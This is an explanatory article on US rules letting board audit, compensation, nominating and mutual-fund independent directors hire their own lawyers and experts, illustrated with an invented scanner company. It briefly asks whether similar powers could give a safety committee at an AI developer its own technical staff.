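# The power of board committees to hire their own counsel and experts

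## Why board committees may need advisers that management did not choose

In the United States, some committees of a company's board of directors have a legal right to hire their own lawyers, accountants and other experts at the company's expense. Management, meaning the chief executive and the officers below, cannot veto these hires. The best-known version of this right comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and belongs to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's financial reporting and its outside auditor. Related rules cover the directors of mutual funds. Boards also give similar powers to special committees, temporary groups of directors that investigate wrongdoing or negotiate a deal in which other insiders have a personal stake. The advisers a committee hires this way are outsiders brought in for a task, not employees.

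### Boards, committees and charters

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. Most directors of large American companies are now outsiders who have other jobs or are retired, and who meet a limited number of times a year. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, estimated that independent directors made up about 20% of large public companies' boards in 1950 and about 75% in 2005.

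"Independent" is a technical term whose meaning varies with the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission set the minimum for audit committees in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond a director's pay, and may not be an affiliate, which is roughly a person who controls the company or an executive of a business that does. Fees to a member's spouse count, as do fees to a law firm in which the member is a partner. The test covers money and control, not how much a director knows about the business, and it excludes most of the people who know the company best because they are on its payroll.

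Boards divide their work among committees, and a charter sets out what each committee must do and may do. The Treadway Commission (1987), a private-sector inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, thought a by-law or a simple board resolution would suffice as a charter. The charter matters because a committee has only the powers that a statute, a stock exchange's listing standards or the board gives it.

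Outside directors work part-time and learn about a company mainly from the people they oversee. The SEC accepted that an audit committee must rely to some extent on management for information, but added that management may lack the incentive to report all of its own questionable practices. According to *The Audit Committee* (McGrane, 2009), audit committee meetings before 2002 often consisted of presentations by executives and internal auditors, followed by questions that members asked "in scripted fashion". In 1999 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, asked how many people would call a committee that asks tough questions the rule and not the exception.

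The Treadway Commission examined 119 fraud actions that the SEC brought between 1981 and 1986 and found that managers had repeatedly overridden their companies' accounting controls. About 69% of the companies involved had an audit committee, compared with 85% of all public companies. The 69% is too high because it leaves out 39 cases in which a committee was unlikely but the researchers could not confirm its absence. Companies with a committee were therefore probably somewhat less prone to fraud, but a committee did not always prevent it.

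Marlow Instruments, an invented company, sells hospital scanners. In January an anonymous employee writes to its audit committee that the company booked $30 million of revenue in December on scanners that hospitals would not accept until February. Without that revenue, Marlow would have missed its profit forecast for the year. The committee's three members are a retired banker, a former hospital administrator and a professor of engineering. They have seen the year's accounts as the finance chief's staff presented them. The finance chief is the obvious person to ask whether the letter is accurate, but she approved the entries and would have lost her bonus if Marlow had missed the forecast.

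### Whom the company's lawyer represents

The committee next considers calling a lawyer. Marlow always uses the same law firm, which advised the finance chief on the wording of the contracts in question.

In principle, it should not matter much whether management chose the company's lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13*, the model for the states' rules on lawyers' conduct, a company's lawyer represents the organization "acting through its duly authorized constituents", which means its directors, officers and employees. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Representing Organizations and Reporting Client Problems* explains that the company is the only client unless it consents to the lawyer also representing one of these people and there is no conflict that prevents it.

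In practice, managers deal with outside lawyers on the company's behalf. The general counsel, who heads the in-house lawyers and usually answers to the chief executive, chooses the outside firm, assigns its work and approves its invoices. A firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to keep those managers happy. The SEC made the same argument about auditors, saying that an auditor who sees management as an employer, with the power to hire, fire and pay, may not have the right incentive to raise concerns.

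The conduct rules deal with part of the problem. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* requires a lawyer to explain who the client is when the company's interests conflict with those of the person the lawyer is dealing with. The lawyer may also represent an officer, subject to the ordinary rules on conflicts, but where those rules require the company's consent, someone other than that officer must give it. If Marlow's firm had also negotiated the finance chief's employment contract on her behalf, it would have two clients whose interests came into conflict the day the letter arrived. If it advised her only as an officer, the company is its only client, but the firm would still be judging contracts it helped to write.

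The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client* describes a similar case. A chief executive asks the company's lawyer to find out who leaked product secrets, and suspicion falls on a marketing director with whom the lawyer works closely. The bar advises the lawyer to make clear who the client is and to consider giving an "Upjohn warning", named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. This tells the employee that the lawyer acts for the company and that the company alone will decide whether to disclose what the employee says. The warning protects the employee from a misunderstanding, but it does not make the lawyer more willing to reach a conclusion that would embarrass a colleague.

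When the committee hires a different firm and the engagement letter names the committee as client, the lawyers take their instructions from the committee. They are still meant to serve the company's interests, because a committee is part of the company and not a separate legal person. But the three directors now choose the firm, define the questions, hear the findings first and can dismiss the firm. At Marlow, nobody who approved the December entries would see a draft.

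The choice of counsel also affects who controls confidentiality. Attorney–client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal, in court or to a government agency, what it told its lawyer in confidence to get legal advice and what the lawyer replied. A lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality is separate and broader. It covers interviews with employees when a company asks its lawyer to investigate alleged wrongdoing, an example that the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Organization as Client* (2022) reproduces from the comments on Rule 1.13. Privilege covers communications, not facts, so Marlow could withhold its lawyers' interview notes from shareholders who sued it, but not the shipping records. In ordinary company business the privilege belongs to the company, so the people in charge decide whether to give it up, which is awkward if they are also under investigation. A committee with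 its own counsel has a much better claim to make that decision itself.

Privilege is narrower for experts who are not lawyers. It can cover an accountant whose help the lawyer needs to give legal advice, so committees often have their law firm hire the accountants. It would probably not cover an engineer who writes routine reports for a board.

Hiring separate counsel has drawbacks besides the fees. Tapestry Networks' *The general counsel's relationship with the lead director and the board* (2013) reports that lead directors and general counsel who met that year cautioned against taking the step lightly, because it can increase friction in the company and the boardroom. A task force report quoted in the Daily Journal's *Full Disclosure* warned that splitting directors and managers into "two separately counseled factions" may produce less open communication and, in the end, worse oversight.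 Marlow's finance staff may well see the arrival of a new law firm as an accusation and say less, just when the committee needs more information from them. This risk carries some weight as an argument against a permanent second lawyer in the boardroom, but much less once an employee has felt the need to write anonymously, because open communication has already failed by then.

### Permission, money, information and staff

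Discussions of "independent advice" tend to run together four things that a committee can have or lack separately.

Permission to hire advisers does not guarantee a committee the money to pay them. Suppose a company's charter lets the audit committee engage a forensic accountant, but the finance chief must sign every invoice above $50,000. The SEC argued that a right to funding would "add meaning" to the right to engage advisers. It worried that both the committee and its advisers might avoid disagreeing with management if management controlled the payment.

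Now suppose the committee's funding is secure, and its accountants ask for the side letters in which Marlow promised hospitals that they could return the scanners. Those letters are in email accounts that the information technology department controls, and that department reports to the finance chief. The committee therefore needs a third thing, access to information, which it can lack even with a signed engagement letter and a full budget. The board can order employees to cooperate, but then the committee is relying on the board's general authority over the company, not on its power to hire. Access matters more as the subject gets more technical. An accountant can do a good deal with a box of contracts, but someone judging a complicated machine needs to operate it and spend time with the people who built it.

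Suppose, finally, that the accountants get everything they ask for, confirm the letter, write their report in May and leave. Next December the committee again has three part-time members and the accounts that a finance department has prepared for them. It has no permanent staff who work there between crises and can recognize what is normal. The Treadway Commission considered giving audit committees such a staff and opposed it. It recommended that committees have standing authority to retain special counsel or experts, but that their everyday support come from existing employees. It said a committee would need a separate staff "only in the most unusual circumstances", and even then not on a continuing basis.

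The nearest thing most companies have to an adviser that management did not choose is internal audit, the employees who check the company's own books and controls. The Treadway Commission called it a valuable in-house source of information and staff for the committee. It wanted the chief internal auditor to meet the committee privately, and the committee to review that person's appointment and dismissal. Day to day, though, the chief internal auditor would report to a senior officer, preferably the chief executive. In 2003 the SEC asked whether audit committees should take over the appointment, pay and oversight of internal auditors. Most commenters on the question opposed a mandate, and the SEC did not impose one.

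### How a permission became a right

Audit committees were voluntary for most of their history. McGrane recounts that the SEC first encouraged them in 1940, after an accounting fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, but did not recommend one for every public company until 1972. The New York Stock Exchange began to require them later in the 1970s, and the other main American exchanges followed in the late 1980s.

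Throughout this period a committee could hire its own lawyer if the board allowed it, and occasionally one did. In *A New Player in the Boardroom* (2004), Hazard and Rock looked back over thirty years and listed the usual occasions, all of them temporary: shareholder lawsuits on the company's behalf, mergers between a parent company and its subsidiary, management buyouts, and internal investigations of misconduct. They predicted that after Sarbanes-Oxley, independent directors, especially those on audit committees, would increasingly have counsel on a continuing basis.

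The first legal requirement applied to banks. They were failing in record numbers around 1990, partly because of fraud and loans to insiders, and the GAO, which audits for Congress, urged a stronger role for their audit committees. According to American Banker's *A Road Map for Audit Committee Lawyers*, a 1991 law required large banks to have audit committees with access to their own outside counsel. The provision, which covers lawyers but not other experts, is still in the U.S. Code (2015). Under the current regulation in the eCFR, it applies to banks with more than $5 billion in assets, a threshold that regulators adjust from time to time. Histories of the subject often omit the 1991 law; McGrane, for example, calls Sarbanes-Oxley the first independent statutory requirement for an audit committee.

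For other companies, the usual starting point is the Blue Ribbon Committee, which the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers set up in September 1998 and which published a "ten point plan" the following February. It contributed indirectly to the hiring power. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999) summarizes all ten recommendations, which concern stricter independence, financial literacy, written charters and franker dealings with auditors. None gives committees the power to engage advisers. The panel recognized that audit committees depend on management and outside auditors for much of their information, but its remedy was better communication with both.

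After Enron collapsed in late 2001 and other scandals followed, a New York Stock Exchange panel proposed on June 6, 2002, in *Corporate Accountability and Listing Standards Committee* (2002), that audit committees be able to retain legal, accounting and other advisers without asking the board. The proposal broke with past practice because committees would need neither the board's permission nor management's. Congress was moving in the same direction, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

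Legislators seem to have given the clause on advisers little thought. The Senate Banking Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), devotes two paragraphs to the case for letting audit committees hire and fire the auditor, and cites several witnesses. It discusses advisers in two sentences and cites only David Walker, the head of the GAO. The passage describes no committee that wanted an adviser and could not get one. Walker also suggested more than the bill offered, telling the senators that audit committee members "may need their own staff".

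Congress gave board committees the power to hire advisers and the money to pay them. This raises two questions. The first is how often committees use the power, since a right that directors seldom exercise may do little to reduce their dependence on management. The second is whether the same power, or something close to it, could support what Walker had in mind at a company that develops advanced AI, a setting he was not thinking of. Such a company would have a permanent technical staff of engineers and scientists, and the board, not management, would hire and dismiss them.

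## The rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges

Congress gave audit committees the power to hire their own advisers indirectly, through the stock exchanges' listing rules. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law on securities trading. Section 10A(m) requires the SEC to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee lacks certain powers, including this one. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3, the exchanges changed their listing standards to match, and companies rewrote their charters. An audit committee that wants to hire a lawyer over the chief executive's objection will probably cite its charter, which contains the power because a company that denies it to the committee can be delisted.

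### From the statute to the charter

In the U.S. Code, section 10A(m)(5) gives each audit committee "authority to engage independent counsel and other advisers" when it decides its duties require them. Section 10A(m)(6) requires the company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", for the outside auditor and the committee's advisers.

Both provisions leave the decision to the committee. Otherwise, a chief executive could accept that the committee may hire lawyers but argue that it does not need these lawyers, or that half the fee would be appropriate. The term "other advisers" is broad enough to cover an engineer or a statistician as well as an accountant, provided the committee needs the help for its duties.

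The funding provision refers to advisers "employed by" the committee. "Employed" most naturally means "engaged" here, because the same provision describes the outside auditor as a firm "employed by the issuer" (the company), and an outside auditor is not an employee. The word is therefore weak support for the claim that a committee may put permanent staff on a payroll.

Rule 10A-3 (*Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the Code of Federal Regulations) repeats the two provisions in paragraphs (b)(4) and (b)(5) and adds one item to the list of things the company must pay for. The exchanges mostly refer to the SEC's rule instead of restating it. Section 303A.06 of the New York Stock Exchange's manual requires an audit committee that satisfies Rule 10A-3. Section 303A.07 requires a written charter that covers the responsibilities in paragraphs (b)(2) to (b)(5), including the power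 to hire and the funding. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(c)(3) requires the committee to have the authority it needs to comply with the same four paragraphs. A company therefore cannot avoid the hiring power by choosing one of these exchanges over the other.

Exchanges may require more than the SEC's minimum, and the NYSE does. A listed company's audit committee must have at least three members. All of them must be financially literate or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. No member has to understand the company's technology. The committee must also help the board oversee compliance with laws and regulations, and discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk.

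The NYSE also requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, though a newly listed company may take up to a year to set one up. The function gives management and the audit committee "ongoing assessments" of risk management and internal controls, and the company may outsource the work to a firm other than its auditor. The committee must meet the internal auditors separately from time to time, and its discussions with the outside auditor should cover internal audit's budget and staffing. The NYSE neither requires the committee to appoint the head of internal audit nor gives it a veto over that person's dismissal.

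### Why the SEC wanted the committee to control the money

When the SEC adopted Rule 10A-3, it reasoned that an audit committee was probably "not equipped to self-advise on all accounting, financial reporting or legal matters". The committee might therefore need advisers other than the ones management had hired, especially where management had a conflict of interest. The SEC expected that these advisers could investigate suspected problems and also do routine work, such as looking for conflicts of interest, checking whether the company was meeting its disclosure obligations, and passing on good practices from other companies.

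Advisers whom management pays may hold back, so the SEC wanted the committee to control their fees, but it asked whether the rule should limit what a committee could spend. The overwhelming majority of commenters on this question opposed a limit, arguing that it would undermine the purpose of the requirement. They thought the committee members' fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to act in the company's interests) and the oversight of the whole board would prevent excessive spending, and the SEC set no limit.

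The board is the main check on the audit committee. Rule 10A-3 protects the committee's budget from management, but it does not stop the board from replacing the committee's members. According to the SEC staff's *Summary of Comments* (Minton 2003), one commenter wanted the board to be fully informed of the committee's deliberations and able to step in if the committee acted against the company's interests. A chief executive with enough allies on the board could use the same argument against directors who had hired an unwelcome investigator. The NYSE makes this harder by requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but the committee's power to hire advisers still depends on its members keeping their seats.

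The SEC's proposal required companies to pay the committee's lawyers but not the committee's own running costs. Some commenters pointed out that management could still put pressure on the committee by refusing small expenses. The SEC agreed and required companies to also pay "ordinary administrative expenses" that are necessary or appropriate for the committee's duties, which the statute does not mention. The SEC gave no examples. Clerical help would presumably qualify, and perhaps a part-time assistant, but a team of engineers probably would not.

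Commenters supported the provision on advisers as the SEC had proposed it. Minton reports that more letters concerned foreign companies than any other subject. Neither the earlier Senate report nor the SEC's release seriously discusses whether outside advisers, hired for one task at a time, would be enough.

### A power that a committee may leave unused

Rule 10A-3 makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing and overseeing the outside auditor, and requires it to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting. But the committee need only "have the authority" to engage advisers, so one that has never hired any still complies.

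The SEC explained in a footnote to its 2003 release that Rule 10A-3 does not require an audit committee to retain independent counsel or prevent it from taking advice from the company's in-house lawyers or regular outside firm. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Compensation Committees* (2012) reproduces the footnote. The rule does not define "independent counsel", and in 2012 the SEC wrote that it did not believe this had caused any uncertainty. That is unsurprising, because a committee may use lawyers who would not count as independent under any definition.

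Suppose Marlow Instruments, the invented scanner company, is listed on the NYSE. After the anonymous letter about December's revenue, its audit committee can hire a law firm with no ties to management, use the firm that helped word the disputed contracts, or leave the matter to the general counsel. Rule 10A-3 permits all three choices. Under the rule, the committee needs nobody's permission to hire the independent firm, but the three directors still have to recognize that they need outside help and be willing to offend colleagues to get it.

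The rules let committees hire advisers but do not require them to. If every committee had to hire a law firm, no executive could take a new firm's arrival as an accusation. But a requirement would also have cost money at thousands of companies with nothing to investigate, and committees that did not want advice could have met it by hiring someone undemanding. Giving committees a power instead of a duty is defensible, but it means the rule's existence is not evidence that they get independent advice.

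### Compensation and nominating committees

In 2010, eight years after Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress gave a similar power to compensation committees, which set or recommend executives' pay. Section 952 of the Dodd-Frank Act added section 10C to the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC implemented it in 2012 with Rule 10C-1, which again works through the exchanges' listing standards.

Under the rule reproduced in Deloitte's *Requirements Under Section 10C*, a compensation committee may "in its sole discretion" retain or obtain advice from a compensation consultant, independent legal counsel or another adviser. The committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing any adviser it retains. The company must provide appropriate funding for "reasonable compensation". The word "reasonable", which does not appear in the audit committee's rule, could give management grounds to dispute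 a bill. However, the SEC's summary of the requirement refers to reasonable compensation "as determined by the compensation committee", which suggests that the committee decides what compensation is reasonable as well as what funding is appropriate.

The bigger difference from audit committees is that Rule 10C-1 makes the committee look into the adviser's independence. Before it selects an adviser, the committee must consider what other services the adviser's firm provides to the company and what share of the firm's revenue comes from the company. It must also consider the firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest, any company stock the adviser owns, and any business or personal relationship with a committee member or an executive. Congress specified all of these factors except relationships with executives, which the final rule added after several commenters asked for it.

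Consulting firms disagreed about the list. Large firms that sold companies many services objected to the factor about other services, because it affected only firms like them. Small firms objected to the factor about revenue, because a single client is more likely to account for a large share of a small firm's income. Both sides had a commercial motive, but together they described the two main ways an adviser can lose its independence. It may hope to sell management other services, or it may depend too heavily on one client's fees. The second danger would be the greater one for a small firm of technical specialists in an industry with only a few large companies.

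Commenters also proposed thresholds below which a committee could ignore an adviser's stockholding, such as 5% of a class of the company's securities or $50,000 worth of stock, but the rule has none. The committee only has to consider the factors, however, and may then hire an adviser who fails all of them. The NYSE's commentary confirms that a committee may select any adviser it prefers, "including ones that are not independent". The committee does not have to assess in-house lawyers, and it does not have to follow the advice it gets.

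According to the SEC, a company must state in its proxy material, the documents it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, whether its compensation committee used a compensation consultant. If the consultant's work raised a conflict of interest, the company must describe the conflict and how it is dealing with it. Audit committees have no equivalent obligation to report the advisers they hire, so shareholders have no comparable way to learn how often those committees hire lawyers or forensic accountants.

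Rule 10C-1 gives the power to hire advisers only to a formal compensation committee. Some boards have no such committee and let their independent directors decide on pay as a group. Those directors must still assess an adviser's independence, but the rule's provisions on authority and funding do not apply to them. The SEC believed that, under state law, a decision by such a group would generally count as a decision of the full board.

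Nominating committees, which look for new directors, have a narrower power that comes from the NYSE, not Congress. The NYSE's commentary states that the committee's charter should give it "sole authority to retain and terminate any search firm" it uses to find candidates, and sole authority to approve the firm's fees. A chief executive who chose the search firm could influence who joined the board and, in time, who sat on its committees. The provision does not mention lawyers or other experts and has no separate clause on funding.

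### The gap for risk, technology and safety committees

The NYSE requires only audit, compensation and nominating committees. A board may also create a committee for risk, technology or safety, but the listing standards give such a committee no right to hire advisers or to receive company funding.

An exception is most likely among banks, because federal rules require the largest to have a risk committee. The Federal Reserve's main rule applies to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the eCFR. A parallel rule covers those with $50 billion to $100 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk committee requirement for covered savings and loan holding companies* sets a similar requirement for certain owners of savings institutions with $50 billion or more.

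Under the main rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the risk committee must be independent and have a written, board-approved charter, and risk management must be its "sole and exclusive function". The parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also requires processes that ensure the independence of the employees who measure and control the bank's risks. These requirements are stricter in some ways than any rule for audit committees, but they do not appear to include a right to hire advisers at the bank's expense. The 1991 law on large banks' audit committees offered a model for such a right, but the Federal Reserve's approach relies on a strong risk department within the bank.

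| Committee | Source of the hiring power | Whom it may hire | Who sets the budget | Test of the adviser's independence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Sarbanes-Oxley section 301; Exchange Act section 10A(m); Rule 10A-3 | Independent counsel and other advisers | The committee | None | Charter, but not the advisers hired |
| Compensation | Dodd-Frank section 952; Exchange Act section 10C; Rule 10C-1 | Compensation consultants, lawyers and other advisers | The committee, for "reasonable compensation" | Committee must consider six factors but may hire a conflicted adviser | Charter; use of consultants and their conflicts |
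| Nominating | NYSE section 303A.04 | Search firms | The committee approves the firm's fees | None | Charter |
| Bank risk | No apparent source in the Federal Reserve's rules | Whomever the charter or board allows | The board, unless the charter gives the committee control | None | No rule on advisers |
| Technology or safety | No listing standard | Whomever the charter or board allows | The board, unless the charter gives the committee control | None | No rule on advisers |

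Suppose that Marlow's board has a product safety committee, chaired by the professor of engineering. An employee writes to her that the software in one scanner sometimes gives patients too much radiation. She wants to hire a medical physicist to test it, but the head of engineering objects to showing the code to an outsider. She has to ask the full board, because the safety committee's charter does not mention advisers. If the letter had been about revenue, the audit committee could have hired its own expert right away.

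The audit committee might be able to hire the physicist instead. Under the NYSE's standards it helps to oversee legal compliance, and a scanner that overdoses patients may well break the rules on medical devices. The accounts might also have to include the cost of a recall. Either reason would connect the physicist's work to the committee's duties. But the physicist would then report to directors whose required expertise is financial, and the inquiry would have to keep to questions of law and accounting. It would be difficult to cover a danger that broke no existing rule and had not yet cost any money. This is a serious limitation for a new technology, because its hazards may appear before anyone has written rules about them.

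The board of a company listed on the NYSE cannot transfer the audit committee's work on compliance to a safety committee. The exchange lets boards move the duties of the compensation and nominating committees to other committees of independent directors, but it makes the audit committee's functions that committee's "sole responsibility".

A board can, however, write the same powers into a safety committee's charter, even copying the wording of Rule 10A-3. Day to day, this could work just as well, since the committee could hire a physicist without asking permission and the finance department would have to pay. But if the board and the committee disagree, the board can withdraw the powers without breaking exchange rules, because it granted them voluntarily.

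### How the exchanges enforce the rules

The sanction under Rule 10A-3 is delisting, which ends trading in the company's shares on the exchange. A company must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of material noncompliance. Before delisting the company, the exchange must give it an opportunity to cure the defect. The SEC expected the exchanges' existing procedures to suffice, since they already provided for notice, a hearing and an appeal. Some commenters wanted fixed deadlines of 30 or 90 days for a cure, but the SEC left the timing to the exchanges. It also chose not to require companies to confirm their compliance periodically, though exchanges may impose that requirement.

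An exchange may let a director who stops being independent through no fault of his or her own stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever ends sooner. For example, a director might be a partner in a law firm that does no work for the company, and lose independence when the company buys one of the firm's clients.

Delisting would hurt the shareholders whom the rules are meant to protect, so it works mainly as a threat. That threat suits defects an exchange can see from outside, such as a charter without the required clause or a committee member who works for the company, but it is poorly suited to obstruction. If Marlow's finance chief delayed paying the committee's investigators, the company might have to notify the NYSE, but only if the breach was material and an executive officer knew about it. The officer who knew would be the finance chief, who was causing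 the delay. Rule 10A-3 gives the committee no procedure of its own for compelling payment, so in practice the directors would ask the board to order it.

### Exemptions and companies outside the rules

The rule on audit committees has few exemptions. The SEC refused to set lower standards for small companies, pointing out that small companies had committed fraud too, and it refused to grant exemptions case by case. Foreign companies on the NYSE may follow their home country's practice on most governance matters, but they still need an audit committee that satisfies Rule 10A-3. In some countries, a separate board of auditors oversees a company's auditors. A company with such a body can qualify for an exemption, but the body must have the same rights to advisers and funding, as far as local law permits.

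The rules on compensation and nominating committees are easier to avoid than the rule on audit committees. The NYSE exempts a company from its requirements for both committees if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors, and Rule 10C-1 does not apply to such a company either. A founder who keeps a majority of the votes can therefore take a company public without these two committees, but the company must still have an audit committee that can hire its own lawyers. Small companies on the NYSE must give their compensation committees the power to hire advisers, but those committees do not have to assess the advisers' independence.

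Newly public companies get extra time to find independent directors. Rule 10A-3 requires only one independent member on the audit committee for the first 90 days after the company's registration takes effect, and a majority for the rest of the first year. Under Nasdaq's version, one member must be independent by the first day of trading (SEC, 2024). These exemptions apply only to independence, so the committee can hire its own counsel and experts as soon as the company lists, even though most of its members could be insiders for the first three months.

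Recent changes to the rules have not concerned committees' power to hire their own counsel and experts. As of June 16, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to Rule 10A-3 since January 2008. The NYSE's 2026 manual shows no amendment to its detailed audit committee section since August 2013 or to its compensation committee section since January 2013.

The largest group outside the rules is companies with no securities listed on an exchange. Congress attached the requirements to listing, so an unlisted company cannot be delisted for failing to meet them. The SEC confirmed that the audit committee requirements do not apply to unlisted companies that file public financial reports, or to companies whose shares trade only through over-the-counter quotation services. A company's size and the danger of its products do not affect whether the rules apply.

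A private company that lists bonds on an exchange can fall under the audit committee rule, because section 10A(m) applies to "any security" listed there, not only to shares. A subsidiary can often rely on its parent's compliance instead. The compensation committee rule, Rule 10C-1, applies only to companies with listed equity, which usually means shares.

These rules therefore do not require an AI developer with no listed securities to let any committee hire an adviser. Its board can grant the power in a charter, on whatever terms it chooses. If the company later lists its shares, its audit committee will gain the power to hire advisers by law, but a safety committee will still have only the power the board has given it.

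## The rules for mutual fund directors

In one respect, the SEC has gone further for mutual funds than for listed companies. A fund that uses any of ten common exemptions from federal law must authorize its independent directors to hire employees, as well as advisers and experts. The directors do not have to hire anyone, but if they have a lawyer, the lawyer must have little or no connection with the firm that manages the fund.

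### Why funds are a special case

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy stocks, bonds or other securities. It is a legal entity with its own board, and its investors are its shareholders, but it usually has no staff. A separate firm, the fund adviser, typically sets up the fund and runs it from day to day, as the SEC's *Role of Independent Directors of Investment Companies* (2001) explains. The adviser's own shareholders may want it to charge high fees, while the fund's shareholders want to pay low ones.

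Suppose a fund called Larch Growth has $2 billion in assets and pays its adviser, Larch Management, 0.6% of that each year, or $12 million. Cutting the fee to 0.55% would save the fund's investors $1 million a year and cost Larch Management the same amount. Larch Growth has no finance chief or general counsel to bargain for it, so its independent directors must negotiate the fee, and they depend on Larch Management for most of their information.

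The Investment Company Act of 1940 gives these directors some leverage. According to the SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2004), a majority of them must approve the fund adviser's contract, and the fund adviser must provide the information they reasonably need to evaluate it. Rule 10A-3 gives audit committees no comparable right to information. A fund's board can also end the contract, though it must then find another firm to run the fund. One director told the SEC that his board had switched fund advisers and would not have done so without an independent chairman.

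The Act's definition of independence excludes people with certain ties to the fund or its managers, including anyone who was recently the fund's lawyer. A former executive of the fund adviser can still qualify, although the SEC called such people "poor choices".

### The 2001 conditions

The Act restricts or prohibits many transactions in which a fund and its managers have conflicting interests. Ten SEC rules, known as the exemptive rules, permit some of these transactions if the fund's independent directors approve or oversee them. Under these rules, a fund can merge with another fund that has the same manager, trade securities with the fund adviser's other clients, or spend its investors' money on marketing its own shares. The SEC estimated in 2004 that about 90% of the 5,132 registered funds relied on at least one of these rules.

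In January 2001 the SEC added three conditions to all ten rules, and funds had until July 2002 to comply. Independent directors must make up a majority of the board and must choose and nominate any new independent directors, and any lawyer who represents them must be "independent legal counsel". A fund that fails a condition loses the exemptions. The fund's adviser benefits from several of the transactions these rules permit, so it has a reason to make sure the board complies.

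The SEC set the condition on lawyers because it had observed that some independent directors relied on a lawyer who also represented the fund adviser or did substantial work for it. Such a lawyer, "however learned and well intentioned", might be reluctant to recommend something the adviser opposed. The SEC still gave much the same reason twenty years later, in its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2021).

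### How directors decide whether a lawyer is independent

If Larch Growth's independent directors want to hire a large law firm, they have to apply the test in Rule 0-1(a)(6), which covers only lawyers who have an attorney–client relationship with them. Directors may also take advice from the fund's lawyer, or even the fund adviser's, without making that person their counsel. The test then does not apply, but the SEC warned that these directors should be aware that they have no counsel of their own.

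The directors first find out what work anyone at the law firm has done for the fund's adviser, its principal underwriter (which distributes the fund's shares) or its administrator (which provides significant administrative services). Work for any company that controls one of these three, or has the same parent, also counts. If Larch Management belongs to an insurance group, for example, the firm's work for the group's car insurer counts, even though that work has nothing to do with mutual funds. The directors look back to the start of the fund's last two completed fiscal years, a period of between two and three years.

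Work for the fund itself does not count against a lawyer, because the SEC thought the interests of a fund, its shareholders and its independent directors nearly always coincide. A lawyer also does not fail the test just because the fund's adviser pays for work done for the fund or its directors, if legal ethics rules allow the payment. Allowing the adviser to pay is hard to reconcile with the SEC's later concern about management paying an audit committee's advisers.

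A majority of the independent directors must make the decision. They must first get the lawyer's promise to give them the information they need and to tell them promptly about any new or increased work for the managers. They must record their reasons in the minutes, which SEC staff can inspect, and review the decision at least once a year. If the lawyer begins or expands work for the managers, the directors have three months to make a new decision or find another lawyer.

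What they have to decide is whether the work for the managers is "sufficiently limited" that it is unlikely to impair the lawyer's professional judgment. The rule has no threshold in dollars or hours. The SEC suggested seven factors for directors to consider:

- whether the work is still going on
- whether the matter is minor or substantial
- whether the client is the fund, the fund adviser or an affiliate, and how close the affiliation is
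- how long the work has lasted
- how important it is to the lawyer and the firm, including as a source of income
- whether it concerns mutual funds
- whether the lawyer who would advise the directors took part in it

Larch Growth's directors could reasonably find the firm independent if other lawyers there spent a few weeks last year on the car insurer's office lease. They almost certainly could not if the firm is also representing Larch Management in the fee negotiation, because the SEC did not believe that directors could "ordinarily" approve a firm that was acting for both sides on the fund adviser's contract. The decision is harder if the firm earns a large share of its income from the insurance group on matters unrelated to funds. The SEC said that even unrelated work could be substantial enough to disqualify a lawyer, but left the judgment to the directors.

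This test is looser than the one the SEC first proposed. Under the proposal, a lawyer could have worked for the managers only if the work was "so limited" that it "would not" affect the lawyer's impartiality (Baker 2001, *Independent Director Rules for Mutual Funds*). Baker, a fund lawyer, thought this seemed to allow only remote or minor conflicts. The final rule requires only that the work be unlikely to harm the lawyer's impartiality.

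The SEC's staff then reassured fund companies in *Investment Company Institute* (2002), a letter to their trade association. The companies feared that a fund would lose its exemptions retroactively if someone later overturned its directors' decision about a lawyer. The staff replied that it would not question a past decision without facts showing that the directors had failed to act in good faith or with care. A fund would also keep its exemptions if the lawyer had concealed work for the managers from the directors. For a particular matter, directors could, in appropriate circumstances, hire a special counsel who had worked for the fund's adviser.

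After the letter, directors who asked the right questions and recorded a reasonable answer had little to fear from the SEC. The rule still requires directors to find out who else their lawyer works for. Some directors had apparently not treated their lawyer's other clients as a problem before.

### Directors who have no lawyer

These rules matter only if the directors have a lawyer. The SEC asked for comments on whether to require one and decided against it, though it expected the new rules to lead many directors to seek independent counsel. In estimating costs, it assumed that the independent directors of about 1,065 funds would have a lawyer to assess, and that those of the other 2,135 funds using the exemptions would choose not to have one. Baker wrote that many smaller funds went without counsel to save money.

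In 2004 the SEC again declined to require independent directors to have a lawyer. But it endorsed an American Bar Association task force's view that the complexity of the law and the conflicts of interest "effectively require" them to seek legal advice. If that view is right, it is perverse that the cheapest way for directors to comply with the rule is to have no lawyer.

### Objections to the condition on lawyers

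The SEC received 142 letters on its 2001 package of fund rules, 86 of them from independent directors. Most fund management companies opposed the condition on lawyers, as did some independent directors and their lawyers. Their objections concerned cost, duplication and the choice of lawyers.

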